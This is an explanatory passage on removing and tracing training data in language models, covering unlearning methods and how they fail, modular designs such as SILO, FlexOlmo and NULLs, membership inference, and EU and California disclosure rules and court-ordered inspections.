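Replaying is also slow. Removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer has to replay about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. An auditor needs to see the records too, because nobody can prove from the final parameters that a document was never used.

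### Why adjusting a finished model falls short

The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of a training step:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient

One way to remove a source's effect from a trained model is to take gradient steps that raise the model's loss on the source's text. Too many such steps ruin the model, so other methods limit the change to the model or also train on text that it should keep.

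Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a limit on methods that use only the deleted data. When two linear models are trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, gradient ascent on the same deleted data drives their predictions apart exponentially. After enough steps, at least one of them must be far from a model retrained without that data. In experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, changing the order of four fine-tuning datasets changed the effect of unlearning on school mathematics scores by more than 20 percentage points. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data.

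Fine-tuning can also reverse most of the effect of unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues had the model Yi-6B unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and code. With one method, accuracy on this text fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the step size. One round of fine-tuning on the same text restored it to about 77%.

That result alone is weak evidence, because any model improves on text it trains on. The right comparison is with a model that never trained on the text. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) makes this comparison using the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning on part of the books reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps, much faster than a model that had never trained on them could learn the same material.

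Compressing a model can reverse unlearning. Developers often round parameters to 4 bits to save memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large gradient changes each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by only about 0.000001, while the rounded values are about 0.00084 apart. Nearly every parameter therefore rounds to the value it would have had without unlearning. The paper cites a 2025 study in which rounding recovered up to 83% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

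*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that 4-bit rounding restored removed content even in models that had passed checks at full precision, though 8-bit rounding did not. *QUAIL* (2026) proposes making the unlearning changes large enough to survive rounding and reports little harm to other knowledge. In Khan and Sohel's tests, however, accuracy on retained text collapsed once the unlearning was robust to rounding.

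Unlearning often also damages related knowledge. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the harm is greatest for retained text that the model represents most like the deleted text. For *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues wrote harmless questions using keywords from harmful text that models had unlearned. For example, if the text explained how to mix an explosive, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The original models could answer these questions, but 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10. The paper's headline figure of 98.7% comes from a search for questions that made the models fail, so it isn't a failure rate for ordinary questions.

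*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven methods on four requirements: forgetting the deleted data, keeping other knowledge, not revealing the deletion, and giving the provider evidence of it. No method met all four. Only one kept other knowledge intact, and its outputs revealed the deletion.

They measure evidence by how much less probable the deleted text has become compared with the retained text. They propose training the model to widen this gap, then having the *original* model draft each answer and rejecting drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This improved the scores, but a provider could then pass the audit while a model trained on the deleted data still writes the answers.

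### Keeping removable text out of the parameters

Removal is easier if developers plan for it before training. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text with few legal restrictions, such as old books, court decisions and permissively licensed code. They put copyrighted and private text in a datastore. Like a kNN-LM, the model combines its own predictions with predictions from similar contexts in the datastore.

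SILO guarantees that text deleted from the datastore contributes to no further predictions, but this guarantee covers only the stored entry. After the deletion, the model predicts exactly as it would with the same parameters and a datastore that had never held the text, provided the builders also redo anything they tuned with that text, such as the mixing weight.

Deleting a text from the datastore does not guarantee that its effect is removed from the whole model if the network's parameters were also trained on the text. Suppose the datastore gives the next word of a novel a probability of 0.90, a network trained on the novel gives it 0.60, and a network not trained on it gives it 0.05. If the datastore has a quarter of the weight, combining it with the first network gives a probability of 0.675. If deleting the novel leaves no neighbours that predict the word, the probability falls to 0.45,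 compared with about 0.04 if the network had never been trained on the novel.

Restricting the training text made predictions much worse, and the datastore recovered most of the loss on average. The table compares perplexity with that of Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the unrestricted text of the Pile:

| Test text | SILO without datastore | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
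| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The averages make SILO look better than it is compared with Pythia, because SILO had a separate datastore of relevant text for each test and Pythia had none. Adding a datastore improves Pythia too. Searching the datastore also makes predictions considerably slower, and in earlier tests, the better perplexity of kNN-LMs did not lead to better generated text.

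Min and colleagues also tested what happens when an author opts out. For each Harry Potter book, they measured perplexity with the other six books in the datastore and again with those six removed. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 the model scored using its parameters alone. The remaining difference comes from books by other authors in the datastore.

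### A separate module for each data owner

A datastore keeps removable text out of the parameters altogether. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, instead give each data owner a separate set of parameters. They use a mixture of experts, a network with several interchangeable modules in each layer and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Building one takes three steps:

1. The developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and gives it to every data owner.
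2. Each owner copies the public model's modules and trains the copies on private data, together with a list of numbers that tells the router when to use them. The rest of the model stays fixed, so that modules trained separately will still work together.
3. The developer combines the modules and the router's lists into one model, without seeing the data.

To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's modules and list. No other part was trained on the data, so the result is exactly the model the developer would have assembled without that owner.

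An optional fourth step weakens this guarantee. After combining the modules, the developer can tune the router on public text, which makes the remaining owners' lists depend partly on any module that is later deleted. For exact removal, the developer has to skip this tuning or repeat it after each deletion. Deleting a module also doesn't remove copies of its text from the public corpus or another owner's data. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets not to overlap, but real text is often duplicated, as when copies of a news article appear across the web.

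The model trained only on public text averaged 36.9 across a range of benchmarks. Adding three further datasets raised the average to 46.7, or 47.8 with router tuning. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, using about twice the computation. In a larger version with seven private datasets, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Removing a single article, however, would mean retraining the whole news module, whose original training used 50 billion tokens.

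### Separate neurons for each source

Giving every article its own module would take far too many parameters and would stop the model from learning across articles. Natively Unlearnable LLMs, or NULLs, instead combine neurons (individual computing units) shared by all articles with overlapping sets assigned to individual articles. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in certain layers into 500 that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". For each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles, a random number generator that starts from the article's title picks 100 sinks in each layer. When the model trains on that article, only those sinks and the 500 shared neurons are active.

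Facts found in a single article tend to end up in its sinks. Updates from every other article interfere with learning such a fact in the shared neurons, while the sinks receive far fewer of these updates. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which lowers the loss on it and leaves little gradient to change the shared neurons. Facts that recur across articles build up in the shared neurons.

The developer can switch an article off by never activating its combination of sinks, or remove it permanently by setting the parameters of those sinks to zero. The experiments used the first method, activating the sinks of the most similar other article instead. This method leaves what the model learned from the article in the parameters, so anyone with the model and the article's title could switch it back on.

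Each permanent deletion disables 1.25% of the pool, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles. About 55 deletions would disable half the pool.

Ghosal and colleagues compared switching an article off with retraining the model without it. They measured the ratio between the probabilities that a 1-billion-parameter model assigned to the right answer to a question and to plausible wrong answers. Switching an article off sharply reduced this ratio for facts that the retrained model couldn't predict, but preserved facts that the retrained model could infer and facts shared with other articles. The average ratio for each of these three kinds of fact was close to the retrained model's. Two standard unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the article's own facts.

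A second model, trained on web text and the Harry Potter books, also matched a model retrained without the books when the researchers switched off the books' sinks. It then relearned the books no faster than a model never trained on them. These measurements don't guarantee that a source's effect is gone, though, and increasing the overlap between sinks made some of an article's facts leak into the shared neurons.

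### How the designs compare

| | SILO | FlexOlmo | NULLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be removed | Any entry in the datastore | One owner's whole dataset | A source defined before training, such as an article |
| Guarantee | Exact, if the parameters never trained on the text | Exact, if router tuning is skipped or repeated | Measured: close to retraining in tests |
| Cost in quality | Average perplexity 12.0, against 11.3 for Pythia | Average score 46.7, against 51.5 for training on all the data together | Average accuracy 56.0%, against 55.5% for a standard model |

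NULLs do not appear to hurt performance, but the test was weak. On one of the four benchmarks, both models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models might show a difference. Nobody has tested whether the separation persists after the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

SILO is the closest of the three to a count-based model because it can remove a single passage exactly, but only from the part of the model that stores text. FlexOlmo suits a publisher that may withdraw its whole archive. NULLs could handle requests about single articles if measured evidence of removal is good enough. With all three, copies of the text in other sources survive the deletion, so someone still has to search for duplicates first.

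### When removal exposes other people's data

Exact removal of one person's data can cause a model to reveal another person's. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on text containing email addresses, gave it 25,000 prompts and recorded the addresses it produced. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first one hadn't. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion.

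Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether randomness in training explained this, the researchers trained five more models on the full data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these did. The newly exposed addresses were already easier for the original model to predict than those that never appeared, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start.

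The same thing can happen in a count-based model. In the corpus of four short documents, "the cat" comes before "sat" in D1 and D3 and before "ran" in D2, so a program that always picks the most likely next token writes "sat". Deleting D1 and D3 makes it write "ran", whose probability rises from 1/3 to 1. If these tokens were email addresses, removing one person's address would expose another's. A datastore has the same weakness, because deleting the nearest entries lets the next nearest take their place.

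After removing a source from an n-gram model, the builder can use the counts to calculate every changed probability before releasing the new model and see which remaining text has become more likely to appear. A developer who retrains a neural network has to look for such text by prompting the network, and other prompts might reveal more.

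## Checking a model from outside when its training text is secret

Most of the checks described so far require the training text, which the developers of the leading models keep secret. Builders of n-gram models can keep their data secret too, so this obstacle is separate from neural computation. Anyone can divide two counts from Google's published n-gram tables to get a probability, but outsiders can't see which pages supplied the counts. If a builder released only text generated by the model, outsiders couldn't recompute any of its probabilities.

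### What each level of access allows

The table shows what an outsider can check about an ordinary neural model. It leaves out contribution, which no one can recover at any level of access, because the network's formula has no separate term for each passage.

| Access | Occurrence | Removal effect | Evidence strength | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Hints, such as long recited passages | No | No | No |
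| Parameters | Better hints, from probabilities | No | No | Can rerun the model but not rebuild it |
| Searchable index | Exact matches | No | Counts of exact matches | No |
| Corpus and parameters | Exact and near matches | Estimates | Counts of exact and near matches | Can train a similar model, if the code is public |
| Full training record | Exact and near matches | Replay without the document | Counts of exact and near matches | Yes |

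A full training record includes the corpus, the code, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the parameters saved during training. Developers can also release only part of this. Alibaba, for example, publishes the parameters of many Qwen models but not their training corpus, so an "open-weight" model does not necessarily have public training text.

Ai2's Olmo models are much more open. Liu and colleagues list public data for every stage of training OLMo 2 32B Instruct: 4,575 billion tokens for pre-training, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for post-training. Apertus, a model family that Swiss universities released in 2025, also has public training data. *OPEN-1B* comes closest to a full record, since outsiders can replay any step of its training.

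### What the law makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Among other things, a provider has to:

- choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens
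- name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type
- list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower)
- say whether it trained on users' data or on text written by AI models

The provider does not have to list individual works in the summary. It can also leave out documents that the model only retrieves when answering a question, so the summary doesn't cover most of what a search assistant cites.

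The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

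Compliance has been poor so far. A few days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), from a research group in Dublin, reported 39 published summaries and about 20 missing ones. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which release. The release matters to an auditor because the number of test questions in the crawl can change abruptly from one release to the next.

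OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out a month later and has the same gaps. Common Crawl is the only dataset it names. OpenAI also crawled other pages itself, but describes the main domains only by category, such as "region-specific portals". The summary says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of the training text, but doesn't identify which text. An auditor looking for a trait passed on by subliminal learning would need that detail.

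Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of their training data, including a high-level summary, on their websites. The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law has no penalties of its own, though the state could probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and names no dataset.

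Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

Even a perfect summary could not explain an individual output. "Four short English sentences about cats and dogs" accurately describes the corpus of D1 to D4. It would be just as accurate if D1 and D3 read "the cat ran" instead of "the cat sat", but the probability of "sat" after "the cat" would then be 0 instead of 2/3. Counts depend on the exact text, which a summary leaves out. A summary is more useful for deciding whom to ask. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they took protected content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

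### Inspection in copyright cases

Courts have given some plaintiffs much more. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a federal magistrate judge in California had adopted an agreed procedure that year for inspecting OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection. On 27 January 2025, the court in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* ordered the company to give the plaintiffs, who were authors, a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025), OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. The plaintiffs objected that this would miss some of the copying, and it would indeed have missed short stories and extracts on web pages. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ordered Meta to produce more of its fine-tuning datasets,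 but not the raw data, because of its size.

Authors suing Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* agreed with the company on a procedure for inspecting its training data, set out in a *Joint Stipulation* filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The authors' lawyers and experts must give five business days' notice before they visit Anthropic's San Francisco office or another secure place that it chooses. They leave phones and cameras outside and work on a computer with no internet connection. The computer has a directory of the training data and some standard Python packages, including NLTK, which can count n-grams, and they can ask Anthropic to install better search tools.

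The inspectors may note which files they found but can't copy any text into their notes. To take an extract away, they save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. Anthropic then has five business days to supply it or object.

An inspection like this can show whether a text is in the training data about as well as a public index could, if the search tools are good enough and the developer has produced everything. But only the parties can run or repeat the search, and it depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines, on which they spent more than 150 hours searching from 1 November 2024. Dataconomy, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of them on 14 November. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for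 two years about its ability to search for *Daily News* articles, and asked for penalties, according to The New York Times (2026), which is itself a plaintiff.

### Guessing from public text and the model's behaviour

Someone without a court order can search public text instead. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a training source, so finding a passage there is a reason to suspect that GPT-6 Astra trained on it. But OpenAI filters the text and removes duplicates, so it may have dropped the passage. Not finding a passage is weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, because the model also trained on partners' archives, users' conversations and synthetic text.

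Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test flags a text if the model's loss on it is unusually low. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces membership inference to Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitations of the target model, called shadow models, some with a given record and some without it. They compared the target's outputs with those of each group to see which it resembled more.

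Shadow models are impractical for a large language model because outsiders can't easily assemble a similar corpus, let alone afford the training. The signal is also weak because the model is trained on most texts only a few times, among trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-duplicates make it harder to distinguish texts that were in the corpus from texts that weren't. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) concludes that the tests have had limited success on pre-training data but work much better on fine-tuning data.

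Even a test with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training corpus, and a test flags 5% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 5 texts that were in the corpus and 99 that weren't, so about 95% of the flagged texts are false alarms.

Published accuracy figures can also be misleading if the test texts from inside the corpus and those from outside it were written at different times. Researchers often need texts that were certainly not in the corpus, and the easiest to find are those written after the model's training ended. A program could then do well without consulting the model, just by looking for recent years, names and events. In a fair test, both groups come from the same source and period, which usually requires the developer to have held back some text at random. Even this is imperfect if the held-out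 text contains near-copies of training text, as the Pile's does.

In a dispute over one novel, the accuser also needs to know how often the test would flag that novel if the model had never trained on it. Measuring this directly requires models trained on the same corpus without the novel. An author who plans ahead can avoid this problem by writing 1,000 random sentences, publishing one chosen by lot, and keeping the rest secret. If the model did not train on the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will assign that sentence the highest probability. The author needs access to the model's probabilities, though, and the model may not learn a sentence that appears only once in its training text.

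Testing a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, helps because random errors average out. If being in the corpus shifts a text's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the shift is too small to detect in one article, so a blogger with a single post could not use this approach. Over 10,000 independent articles, the random error in the average is 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift is detectable if the comparison articles are otherwise similar.

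### Answering queries without releasing the text

A developer could let outsiders check whether a string occurs in its corpus without publishing the corpus. Marone and Van Durme's Data Portraits do this with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each string in the corpus, several hash functions each pick a place in the row, and the program sets the bits there to one. To look up a string, the program applies the same hash functions and checks the bits at the places they pick. If any bit is still zero, the string was not in the corpus, and if all are one, it probably was. With ten bits per string and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of absent strings match by chance.

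Such a filter hides the text only partly. Suppose a service confirms any five-word sequence that occurs in the corpus. Someone who knows four consecutive words of a private letter in the corpus could try every word in the dictionary as the fifth, move along one word and repeat, and eventually read the whole letter. Limiting queries or storing only separate chunks of text, instead of every overlapping sequence, makes this harder but also makes legitimate searches less thorough.

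Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer built the filter from the real corpus. A cryptographic commitment can help. Before training, the developer computes a short fingerprint of each document with a hash function designed so that nobody can feasibly find another document with the same fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs, until only one is left, and publishes that one. To prove later that a document is in the committed corpus, the developer reveals only one other fingerprint at each level. For the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, that would be 32 fingerprints and no other text. An inspector in a secure room could also use the published fingerprint to check that the developer had not changed the data since publishing it.

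A developer could commit to one corpus and train on another. To rule this out, someone has to replay the training, as the software for *OPEN-1B* allows. An auditor could check a random sample of steps. If 1% of the steps used undeclared text, an auditor who checked 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a single undeclared document was used in only one of 100,000 steps, the chance of finding it would be 0.3%.

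Normally the auditor has to see the text in each replayed batch. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, could in principle keep the text secret, but computing such a proof takes far more work than the calculation itself. A replay also doesn't show where the text came from, so a developer that trained on scrambled copies of a benchmark would pass.

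### Reasons for secrecy

xAI's case against California rests largely on competition. The company calls its datasets trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. The Knight Institute argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs this information and that providing it does not appear to be an undue burden.

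Competition is a reasonable argument for keeping the full list of sources and their proportions secret. It is a much weaker argument for refusing to answer a question about one document, because a rival would learn almost nothing from the answer, although millions of such answers could reveal what the corpus contains.

Disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright claims. In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025), Gray pointed to the company's contracts with news organisations. Those contracts don't help an author who has no such contract and can't find out whether their work was used.

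Privacy is the best reason not to publish a whole corpus. Liu and colleagues warn that even OLMoTrace could make personal information in the training data easier to find. But privacy is a poor reason to refuse people who ask about their own data and can prove who they are. It is also a poor reason to turn away an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement, as the inspectors in the *Bartz* case had to.
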